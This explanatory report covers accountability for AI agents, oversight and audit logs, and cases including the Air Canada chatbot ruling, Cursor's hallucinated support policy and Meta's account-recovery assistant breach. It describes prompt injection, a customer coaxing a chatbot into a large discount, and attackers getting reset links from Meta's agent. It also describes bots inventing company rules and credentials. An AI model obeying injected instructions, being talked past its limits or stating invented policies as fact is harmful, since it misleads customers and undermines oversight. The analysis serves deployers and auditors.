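# AI agents in customer support, research assistance and healthcare intake: what each needs for accountability

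## What a workplace AI agent is made of, and what accountability asks of it

An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Companies and hospitals use agents, and simpler assistants built on the same models, to answer customers, search and summarise documents for staff, and question patients before a visit. The software does this work in the organisation's name. Accountability here means being able to establish, when something goes wrong, whether the software or a person broke a rule and who must answer for it.

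A typical customer support task is a refund. A customer writes that a jacket arrived torn and asks for the money back. The agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, refunds the money through the payment system and writes a reply. Each request an agent makes to another system, whether to read information or to take an action, is a tool call. This refund takes about three.

In research assistance, an employee might ask which supplier contracts expire before the summer. The software searches the company's files, opens a few and writes a summary with links. It changes nothing in any system, but the employee may act on the summary, and the search may have opened files the employee had no right to see.

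Healthcare intake is the collection of a patient's information before a clinician sees them. A few days before an appointment, the software asks the patient about symptoms, medicines, allergies and past illnesses, choosing each question based on the previous answer, and writes a history for the doctor. A mistake at this stage can affect treatment decisions.

Support and research are already common uses of agents. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 people by a company that sells tools for building agents, 26.5% gave customer service as their main use and 24.4% gave research and data analysis. Only 6% worked in healthcare. Large companies have moved fastest. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion that were scaling agents in some part of the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while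 the share among smaller ones stayed at about 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* highlights knowledge management from the same survey, which at 11% of respondents was second only to IT among the functions where companies were scaling agents.

### Chatbot, copilot, agent

Chatbots, copilots and agents can be distinguished by what each may do without a person. A chatbot answers questions but changes nothing in other systems, and its answers usually reach the customer without an employee reading them first. A copilot searches, summarises and drafts for an employee, who decides what to do with the result. An agent may act on its own. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the software plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. In its example, an agent handles receipts from a business trip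 by transcribing each photo, extracting the amount and vendor, and filing the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

The same product can fall into any of these categories, depending on how the deployer (the organisation that puts it to work with its customers, staff or patients) sets it up. An auditor therefore learns little from the product's name. A refund assistant is a chatbot if it explains the policy, a copilot if it prepares a refund for an employee to release, and an agent if it releases the money itself.

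The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, separates an agent's action-space, meaning the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it can choose its own steps. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. An intake agent might choose every question freely but be able to write to only one draft field in the patient's record, whereas a refund agent might follow a rigid script and still move money. Narrowing the action-space limits the damage an agent can do, while narrowing autonomy makes its behaviour easier to predict.

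### The agent stack and who controls it

The agent stack is the set of layers that make up an agent: the model, its instructions, its data sources, its tools, its identity and permissions, its logs, and the route to a human. Four parties have a hand in it. They are the developer that trains the model, the vendor of the platform around it, the deployer and the user. (A vendor is any company that supplies the deployer with a model, a platform or a finished agent, so a model developer can be one too.)

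The developer controls the model. A deployer can choose which model to use and sometimes train it further, but it cannot directly correct the model's inner workings. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams whose agents served real users; 17 used closed models, and 14 used models without training them further. Switching to a newer model can break an agent that worked well, so teams sometimes keep the older model running. An audit log, the stored record of who or what did what, when, with which data and on whose authority, therefore needs to include the model version.

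The deployer writes most of the instructions, which set out the agent's role, the refund policy and the cases it should hand off. Users add their own by typing. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), a talk on a survey of AI engineers, reported that 61% of respondents had built their own system for managing instructions, while running the model was the part that teams most often bought. Anthropic suggests that a deployer might instruct the agent to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. A model can misread that instruction, but a payment system that rejects larger transfers enforces the limit regardless. IMDA accordingly separates rule-based and structural controls from controls written into the instructions.

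The deployer also decides which data sources the agent can search, but it does not write everything in them. Customers send emails and upload documents, and an attacker can hide commands in that material, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells an agent to forward the last ten messages in the inbox to a stranger. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks and adds other defences, but does not guarantee that these will stop every attack.

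Platform vendors and other software companies build the tools, and the deployer switches them on. The most important difference among tools is whether they can only read data or can also write it. An assistant that answers questions about files usually needs only read access. A refund agent needs write access to payments, and an intake agent needs write access to at least a draft of the record.

Every tool call also runs under some identity. The deployer can give the agent its own account or let it use the user's account, in which case the user's rights are supposed to limit what the agent can reach. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed mirrored its users' permissions in this way, but the agent could still get around them where tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

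No single party controls the logs. The platform vendor determines which events and fields its software can record. The deployer decides whether to turn recording on, who may read the logs and, within its legal duties, how long to keep them. The model developer and the operators of outside tools may hold their own records, which the deployer might have to request.

The deployer is almost entirely responsible for providing a route to a human. A handover is the transfer of a conversation or decision from the agent to a person. A vendor can supply the button for it, but rarely the staff to receive it, such as a nurse who reads in the evening that a patient has chest pain.

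### Three kinds of human oversight

People oversee AI agents by approving an action beforehand, watching it live with the power to step in, or reviewing it afterwards. Approval can stop a wrong refund before the money leaves, but it makes the customer wait. Live watching needs enough attentive staff. Review comes too late to stop a wrong refund, but it can reveal a pattern across many refunds.

IMDA's four levels of human involvement combine approval, taking over and auditing. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the second, a person approves significant steps, such as a payment, and can take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as payments above a set amount, or when something fails. At the loosest level, the agent needs no approval, and people may audit its actions afterwards.

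Approval is a weaker check when people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and its coding product now lets them approve a whole plan before work starts. IMDA recommends that organisations track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. Some users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Programmers can usually test or undo what an agent has done, so this pattern may not apply to patient interviews.

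Timing seems to matter for live oversight in customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found signs that supervisors who took over before a customer's mood had hardened could partly limit the decline in service quality.

The phrase "human in the loop" can cover all three kinds, which makes it a poor basis for comparison. Anthropic had its own model classify almost a million tool calls by its business customers' agents. It estimated that 73% of the calls had a human in the loop in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic could not see checks that customers ran elsewhere, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents make many small calls per task.

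### Five questions for an auditor

Oversight leaves evidence only if the software records it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that are often confused. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with a policy and can assign responsibility for violations. Auditability means that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence. The paper argues that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

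Nian and colleagues use the running example of a company agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. They write the auditor's verdict as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action, *c* its context, *ν* the finding that it complied or violated, *r* the responsible component or chain, and *σ* the protection on the record. Each element corresponds to a question, and if the auditor lacks any one of the answers, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

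A log can include a line for every database query but omit what the agent asked for and what came back, so nobody can reconstruct what happened. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields preserved for each action. A system can score 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

An auditor needs to know the context in which an agent acted. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first email, the agent rewrote it, and a person approved the second version. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the first attempt passed the check or a retry got past it. Current tools rarely record retries, fallbacks and approvals as distinct phases.

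*Did it comply?* This question has three possible answers: yes, no, and undecidable from the record.

To establish who was responsible for an action, an auditor may have to trace it from a user to an agent, then to an add-on skill, a tool and an outside service, with a human approval at some point. Logs tend to record only the last step. If one agent hands a task to another and only the second agent's call is logged, the auditor can tell which agent carried out the task but not where it originated. This breaks provenance, the trail from a statement or action back to the source or instruction that produced it.

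*Can the evidence be trusted?* Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of a log on four levels:

- Level 0: no protection. Someone can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: append-only. Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds them to one another.
- Level 2: hash-chained. Each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint that links it to its neighbours, so a change to one invalidates the links that follow.
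- Level 3: signed. Digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it.

Integrity comes first in practice, because the other four answers are only as reliable as the record behind them. Signing a log protects it only from that point on, and someone may have altered the entries before then. Of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues compared, only two offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

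The framework has gaps that its creators acknowledge. They drew their evidence from their own tools and open-source projects, have not yet fully audited a deployed system, and do not say how high a score is high enough. The five questions are best read as a checklist that has not yet been calibrated. Even so, a hospital or retailer would probably need answers to all five after a complaint.

### A rule that nobody can check

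The following case is invented. A shop has a rule that refunds above $100 need a supervisor's prior approval. Its support agent pays a customer $240, and the log for that conversation looks like this:

| Time | Event | Fields in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Customer message | Conversation number, text |
| 10:03 | Tool call: look up order | Order number, price $240 |
| 10:09 | Tool call: issue refund | Order number, amount $240, result "paid" |
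| 10:10 | Reply to customer | Conversation number, text |

The four lines of the log are not enough to tell whether the refund complied with the rule about prior approval. A supervisor may have approved it at 10:07 in a chat window that the log does not cover. Perhaps nobody approved it. Or a supervisor may have approved it at 11:30, after a colleague noticed the payment, which would be too late to comply. Adding every intermediate step of the model's reasoning and the records of ten thousand other refunds would not rule out any of these possibilities.

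Nian and colleagues prove the general point, a result they call consequential though not deep. An auditor can decide whether a rule was followed only if every field the rule requires appears somewhere in the logged steps that bear on it. If one field is missing from all of those steps, the auditor can't decide, however many events the log contains. The refund rule requires the amount, the time of payment, the approval decision, the approver and the time of approval. The amount alone is enough to check a $60 refund, so the log is insufficient only for refunds above $100, where the shop wanted a supervisor involved.

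To show whether a supervisor approved a refund, the log needs to record the decision, its time, the approver's identity and role at that moment, and the refund and amount approved. The role matters because the rule requires a supervisor, so a colleague's consent does not count. The amount matters because approval for $140 must not pass as approval for $240. The log also needs an explicit entry for "no approval requested", because an empty field could mean that nobody approved or that the software failed to record it. Nian and colleagues regard telling those two apart as an open measurement problem. Even with these fields, at integrity level 0, a person with access to the log could type in a supervisor's name a week later.

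These fields are simplest to create at the point where the rule applies. In one design that Nian and colleagues describe, a separate program sits between the agent and its tools, holds a risky call until a reviewer decides, and writes the decision to a signed log. Apart from the reviewer's time, this takes milliseconds. If the software never wrote a field, no later analysis of the log can restore it, though an investigator might find evidence outside the log, such as the supervisor's chat message.

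A trace of steps and tool calls, like the table above, is good enough for finding out why an agent was slow or quoted the wrong price, but it isn't enough to answer the supervisor question. Many organisations already have such traces. In LangChain's survey, 89% had some means of observing their agents, and 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls.

Even a good log has two limits. First, the proof covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "tool X requires prior approval". A rule like "do not reveal anything that could identify the customer" requires judgement about meaning, as do most of the rules a hospital would want an intake agent to follow. Second, logging everything can conflict with privacy, because a complete log of a patient interview is another copy of the patient's history that someone has to protect. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction and selective recording,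 but do not show how much information can be withheld from an auditor before the verdict becomes unreliable.

Detection delay, the time between a failure and its discovery by the organisation responsible, also matters. The right fields make a violation discoverable as soon as the software writes them, but a person or an automatic check still has to look for it.

### What teams did with their agents

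*Measuring Agents in Production*, first posted in December 2025, is the most detailed account of how teams kept agents under control that year. Besides the 20 interviews, Pan and colleagues collected 306 survey responses and kept the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. The study ran from April to November 2025. Respondents could skip questions, so many of the percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

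Of the 60 agent systems with data, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had set the sequence of work in advance. One insurance-approval agent, for instance, always looked up coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks, and could make its own choices only within each stage. Some teams also limited the harm a mistake could do. Six gave their agents read-only access, and three ran them in a sandbox, a closed copy of the real system. Of the surveyed systems, 52% served employees and 40% served outside customers. Interviewed teams said they started with employees because errors there did less harm and a colleague was on hand to notice them.

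Human checks were the most common method, appearing in 74% of 31 answers. A second model judged the output in 52%, and fixed rules were used in 42%. Every interviewed team that used a model as judge also used people. The model scored its confidence, and experts reviewed the doubtful cases and a random sample of the confident ones. The 74% includes both experts who test an agent during development and staff who approve its suggestions in daily use, so it does not mean that a person checked three quarters of all outputs.

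Few respondents saw accountability as their main challenge. Asked to rank their challenges, 38% put technical performance first, 17% compliance and user trust, and 3% transparency and governance, which included who is liable for an agent's decisions. Only 29 people answered that question. The sample also leans towards the researchers' professional networks and, for the interviews, the Americas. It probably over-represents teams that were proud enough of their systems to talk about them.

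Later surveys show the same checking habits but give agents much more power. In LangChain's survey, conducted in late November and early December 2025, 59.8% of respondents reported using human review and 53.3% reported using models as judges. In May and June 2026, Notion, Amplify Partners and Vercel surveyed about 1,050 people who build with AI. Of those using agents, 10% restricted them to reading data, 65% let them write data with a human in the loop, and 25% gave them full autonomy. Notion's figures put the share with write access at 90%, and Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) puts it at 89%, up from 52% a year earlier. The two years' samples are separate, so some of the increase may come from who answered, but even with a generous allowance for that, write access had become normal.

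Controls had changed less. Human approvals (73%) and access limits (60%) were the most common, much as in the 2025 interviews, and Amplify Partners found no consensus on other controls. When Notion and its partners asked teams what they monitored most closely in live use, allowing up to three answers, 56% chose quality or task success, 48% chose cost, and 15% chose safety or policy. Measured by task success, a $240 refund to a customer with a torn jacket counts as a success whether or not a supervisor approved it.

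## Air Canada's chatbot: who answers for what a support agent says

In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had followed wrong advice from the chatbot on its website. The chatbot had only answered a question about fares, without moving money or changing a booking, and the airline refused to honor the answer. Although the sum was small and the technology was already old, lawyers now usually start from this case when they ask who is responsible for what support software tells customers.

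### A question about bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another Air Canada page, where the policy excluded requests made after the trip.

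Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and a representative said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, in Canadian dollars. There was no evidence of whether the representative said when a customer had to apply. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38, then applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link in the answer, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

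Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid for the two flights and what they would have cost at $380 each plus taxes and charges. The damages are probably $20 too low. The two tickets add up to $1,640.36, but Rivers used $1,630.36, and the total for one of the reduced fares is $10 more than its listed parts add up to. Readers can find these errors because the decision itemises the calculation.

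### How the tribunal found negligence

Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term "negligent misrepresentation", but Rivers read the complaint that way. Negligent misrepresentation is a careless false statement that causes someone who relies on it to lose money. A claimant must show that each of its five elements is more likely than not.

The first is a duty of care, which Rivers found in the ordinary relationship between a company and its customer. The second is an untrue or misleading statement, which was hardly in doubt because the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page.

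Air Canada's main reply to the third element, negligence, was that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. For the same reason, Rivers found the fourth element, reasonable reliance, because Moffatt had no way of knowing which part was right. On the fifth, loss resulting from that reliance, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at the last minute at full price. Moffatt had asked about the discount before booking and pursued the refund for months, which fitted that account.

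The airline also argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat window. If the argument had succeeded, the customer would have had nobody to claim from, since a chatbot has no money and nobody can sue it.

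Courts had rejected similar arguments about older machines. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman points to a 1972 case in which an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal its computer had produced. In his view, the Air Canada decision applies an established principle to chatbots but does not adequately explain why the airline was negligent.

### A screenshot against missing records

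That explanation is thin partly because Air Canada gave the tribunal no account of how its chatbot worked. The airline also relied on terms in its tariff, the document that sets out its fares and conditions, but didn't supply the text, so Rivers rejected the contractual defence. It denied all of Moffatt's allegations in general terms but offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare had been. Rivers therefore drew an adverse inference, meaning an assumption that a party withheld evidence because it would not have helped, and accepted the $380 that Moffatt remembered from a phone call as the value of the fare.

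Sookman suggests a defence that Air Canada could have tried. It might have shown how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not careless. To run that defence, a company needs records that it made before the dispute began. The elements of the claim indicate which ones:

| Point to settle | What the tribunal had | What a deployer would need to keep |
|---|---|---|
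| What the chatbot answered | The customer's screenshot | The full transcript, with times, links and any warnings on the screen |
| Whether the answer was wrong | A screenshot of part of the policy page | The policy text in force that day, with its version and dates |
| Whether the company took care | Nothing on the chatbot's design or testing | The source the answer drew on, test results, earlier complaints and corrections |
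| Whether the customer reasonably relied on it | The customer's account, including the phone call | A recording or note of the call as well as the chat |
| How much the customer lost | The customer's recollection of the fare | The fares on sale on the booking dates |

The source of the answer is the hardest of these to keep. If an employee wrote the chatbot's replies in advance, an investigator can look up the entry and see when it went out of date. A language model may compose a new reply each time, and a later test may not reproduce the old one. The deployer therefore has to store the retrieved passages, the instructions and the model version when the reply is generated. With these, an investigator can tell whether the policy page was wrong, the search missed the right page, or the model misread it, and so which repair is needed.

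A complete transcript would have confirmed Moffatt's account, so it would not have won the case for Air Canada, but it could have ended the dispute much sooner. An employee handling the refund form on 17 November 2022 could have compared the transcript with the policy and seen the contradiction. The airline did not admit that the chatbot's words were misleading until 8 February 2023, 89 days after the chatbot gave them. A search of stored transcripts could also have shown how many other grieving customers received the same answer.

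### The limits of the decision

The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case on written submissions, with an employee representing Air Canada. Its decision does not bind courts elsewhere. An article on the legal site Mondaq notes this for American courts, and Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) notes it for English courts, though it expects English judges to reason in much the same way. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, *Moffatt* is apparently the only authority directly on whether a company owes a duty of care for its chatbot's statements, and the tribunal cited no earlier authority when it found that duty. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) therefore overstates the ruling when it says the case established that companies are liable for their AI systems' statements.

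Air Canada's chatbot may not have resembled current systems. According to *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, an airline spokesperson said the chatbot was developed before generative AI became available. Rivers, who decided the case, heard nothing about this and did not consider how much care a company must take with software that writes answers no employee has seen. The case also did not involve software that acts on a customer's account, where a mistake can do harm before anyone has relied on a statement.

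No vendor took part in the case either. Meghan Bridges, a lawyer quoted by National Magazine, considers it an open question whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to a customer with whom it has no contract. Another lawyer, Kirsten Thompson, compares the likely dispute to an employer blaming a staffing agency for a temporary worker while the agency blames the employer's training. Contracts and insurance may shift the cost between the developer and the company using its AI, but Moffatt would still have dealt with Air Canada.

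### Cursor's invented device rule

A later incident did involve generative AI. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. Those who wrote to customer support received an email from "Sam" saying the logouts were deliberate because Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", as quoted by eWeek. Sam was a bot, and the rule was a hallucination, a false statement that a model produces and presents as fact.

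Users posted the answer on Reddit and took it as official, and several said they were cancelling. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, a company representative corrected the answer on Reddit about three hours later. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, citing The Register, reports that co-founder Michael Truell apologised and attributed the logouts to a fault in how the software managed login sessions.

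Air Canada's customer could at least have followed a link to the correct rule, but Cursor's customers had nothing to check the email against. The bot used a human first name, so they had no reason to suspect software. They were reporting a technical fault, and the invented rule led them to complain about a policy instead. If the bot had been able to state a company rule only when it could cite a document containing it, the lack of a document would have been a reason to hand the case to an employee, who might have recognised the fault. Cursor corrected the error faster than Air Canada did, but only after customers had argued about it in public, and Fortune described a wave of cancellations.

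### A German court on a bot that made things up

On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled on a chatbot that had invented facts about the company that deployed it. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and published the judgment. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors are doctors known in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 the chatbot on the company's website answered three simple questions by calling the two doctors specialists (*Fachärzte*), a title that requires recognised further training and an exam. Neither doctor held that title, and two of the three specialist titles the chatbot gave them do not exist.

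After a warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off. It then added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt* and a filter that removed the word from replies. The company refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims, so the association sued. Aesthetify argued that the system worked autonomously and that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the false answers. It added that a contractor had built the chatbot using only the company's own website texts, which contained no false claim about the directors.

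The judges treated the chatbot as a technical tool that Aesthetify used to speak to customers, and its answers as the company's own conduct. The quick repair counted against Aesthetify because it showed that the company had been able to control what the chatbot wrote. Aesthetify could not blame its contractor, since German competition law makes a company answer for those it commissions. The court also found the error foreseeable because people considering cosmetic treatment would obviously ask about a doctor's qualifications.

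Keeping a record of its sources would not have protected Aesthetify. The source texts were correct, but the court still held the company responsible because this claim did not depend on whether it had been careless. The association sought and obtained an order to stop the false statements, backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation. In a negligence claim for compensation, evidence of testing could matter more. The judges allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and in June 2026 DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) described the case as still on appeal. DLA Piper had found no similar American decision, but noted that a California law enacted in 2025 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

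### Authority, and when a customer may rely on an answer

A company may accept that a chatbot is its own but deny that the chatbot had authority to promise anything. In agency law, where an agent is a person who acts for someone else, that denial can fail because of apparent authority, which makes a company honour what its agent agrees to if the company's own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe the agent could agree to it. In an academic email discussion of *Moffatt*, the barrister Matthew Hoyle wrote that a company that puts a chatbot on its website gives the chatbot apparent authority to answer customers' questions, just as if an employee were typing the replies.

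In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim against the operator of a general AI app that had given a user the wrong address for a university campus. The app had promised the user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in that court. City News Service reported that the court held that AI has no capacity to make a legally binding declaration. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, adds that on the court's reasoning AI cannot act as anyone's agent either. Because the app was not a shop's own support channel, the decision does not settle what would happen to a retailer whose chatbot promised a refund.

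English law may hold a company liable for what its chatbot says without treating the chatbot as its agent. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, also assumed that AI has no legal personality. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce considers liability more likely when a company presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. The negligence may then lie more in how people designed, tested and deployed the system than in the false statement itself.

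The Mondaq article argues that when a chatbot lacks authority, its promise may not change the contract, but the company can still have misled the customer or have a duty to investigate and correct the error. A chatbot can also create a problem without writing anything false. If a bank's customer types "I dispute this transaction" and receives a polite reply, the message may never reach the staff who handle disputes. Under US rules on electronic transfers, a qualifying notice from a customer starts a formal process for resolving errors. Whether a chat message qualifies depends on its content, the channel and the bank's disclosures. A bank would therefore need to record where each such message went as well as the reply.

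The article also concedes that customers cannot reasonably rely on every answer. They have less reason to rely on a public chatbot that gives office hours than on one inside their account that addresses them by name and states a payment deadline. A general warning that answers may contain errors carries some weight, but less when the company has given the chatbot access to account data and made human help hard to reach.

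How the customer obtained the answer matters too. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot issued a coupon for 80% off an order worth thousands of pounds. The customer had reportedly spent an hour persuading it to raise the discount, and the business cancelled the order. A customer who has pushed a chatbot that hard has good reason to doubt the result, whereas Moffatt had asked an ordinary question and received a rule that looked normal. The Hamm judges left open whether a company is responsible for answers that a user provokes with loaded questions.

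The judges rejected Aesthetify's claim that customers know chatbots make mistakes and check what they read. They reasoned that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust. Sookman is less sure, and asks in National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI you know is unreliable. The Taskforce's statement allows a result between the two. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a court could reduce a claimant's damages if their own carelessness contributed to the loss. To argue for this, a company would have to prove what the customer saw, so Liang advises providers to keep dated versions of their on-screen warnings and terms.

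## Meta's account-recovery assistant: a support agent that could act

In spring 2026, an AI support tool at Meta sent some password reset links to strangers, who used them to take over Instagram accounts. This went on for more than six weeks. Air Canada's chatbot could harm only customers who believed its answers, but Meta's tool harmed people who had never written to it. Meta reported the incident to several US state attorneys general, and its filings in Maine and Nebraska are the best public record of what happened.

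### Help for people locked out

People who lost access to a Facebook or Instagram account often could not reach anyone at Meta, so some complained to their state governments. In an earlier letter to Meta, excerpted in *41 state attorneys general tell Meta to do better*, officials urged the company to spend more on preventing takeovers and helping victims. "We refuse to operate as the customer service representatives of your company," they wrote.

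In December 2025 Meta announced an AI support assistant that it said would make recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). The assistant launched in March 2026. Help with regaining an account started in the United States and Canada, according to *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, a report in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS. Meta had some reason to expand this kind of support. The company said automated agents helped 30% more users in those two countries recover hacked accounts in 2025, according to Isaac and Tan's New York Times report *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026). The figure comes without a baseline or a count of accounts that went to the wrong person.

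Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the recovery tool High Touch Support. A locked-out user could ask it to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected any address that did not belong to the account, but because of a bug in what Meta calls a separate code path, it sent the link anyway. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. An intruder could then see the owner's contact details, date of birth and private messages.

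Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May 2026. The same day, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled every reset link that the path had produced. It also put all potentially affected accounts behind a security check and told their owners to choose new passwords. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

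The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026), however, relays claims that takeovers continued on 2 June, a day after Meta declared the problem fixed. The internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw record a decision to pause "one ongoing experiment", a password-recovery chat, and leave all other products on. The documents and the letter are consistent if that experiment was the only way into the faulty code, but Meta has not publicly said that it was.

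### Why 20,225 is an upper bound

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give the total as 20,225 people, including 30 in Maine. In Nebraska, Meta counted 37 people and explained how it decided whom to include. It included people who had no two-factor authentication, whose password had been reset through the tool, and whose account an unauthorised party had probably accessed. Meta called the number an upper bound because account owners may have made some of the resets themselves.

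The uncertainty follows from the bug. The tool was meant to let owners back into their accounts, and some of them presumably asked for the link at an address that Instagram did not have on file. Without a working check that the address matched, an owner's reset and a thief's reset left much the same trace. A working check would have stopped the thief and recorded the match for every reset.

This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, which broke the news of the Maine filing, reported the maximum as a minimum by writing "at least 20,225". The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) presented the figure both ways. The maximum also holds only if Meta's starting date is right, since any earlier misuse would raise it.

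Meta's internal documents give a larger figure of roughly 34,000 affected accounts, with 20,000 breached and more than 3,500 usernames changed, according to Isaac and Tan. The other 14,000 may be accounts where someone triggered a reset but could not log in, though that is a guess. It is also uncertain where the 20,225 people live. *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026), published by the compensation claims site ClaimDepot, places them all in the United States, but Maine's form requires only the total number of people affected.

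### A bug or a bad design

Meta maintains that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Its spokesperson Andy Stone told the New York Times that internal back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". Security specialists blamed the design. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that the model "was given privileged actions without privileged access controls" (*High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, Reuters report in Khaleej Times, 2026).

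According to Meta, the fault was in the tools layer of the agent stack, where software failed to block a request that the model had passed on. Westnedge's complaint concerns the identity and permissions layer, because the agent could trigger a password reset without the requester proving their identity.

These accounts largely describe the same gap. Checking that an address belongs to an account before sending the link is an access control on a privileged action, so Meta's letter supports Westnedge's statement. The disagreement is about the repair. If one check failed, Meta needs to restore it, but if Meta was wrong to leave only one check between a chat and a password reset, another bug could do the same damage even after that check is restored.

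Experts told Reuters that the chatbot had fallen to prompt injection. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the episode hardly qualified, because the attackers had simply asked. He agreed with the critics about the design, however, and faulted Meta for wiring a chatbot into the whole recovery process. Training the model to spot malicious instructions would have helped very little, because a thief asking for a link at a new address looks exactly like an owner who has lost the old one.

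The Next Web assumes that a human employee would have verified the caller. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), is less sure, because people also talk human support staff into handing over accounts. An employee might well have been fooled, but attackers would have had to fool employees thousands of times to take over thousands of accounts, and some employees would have grown suspicious.

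Meta's notices omit two facts that would show how much the AI itself contributed. One is whether an ordinary web form could have reached the faulty code without the chatbot. If so, Meta is right that the AI was incidental. The other is whether Meta had also instructed the model to compare addresses, and so was relying on it as a safeguard.

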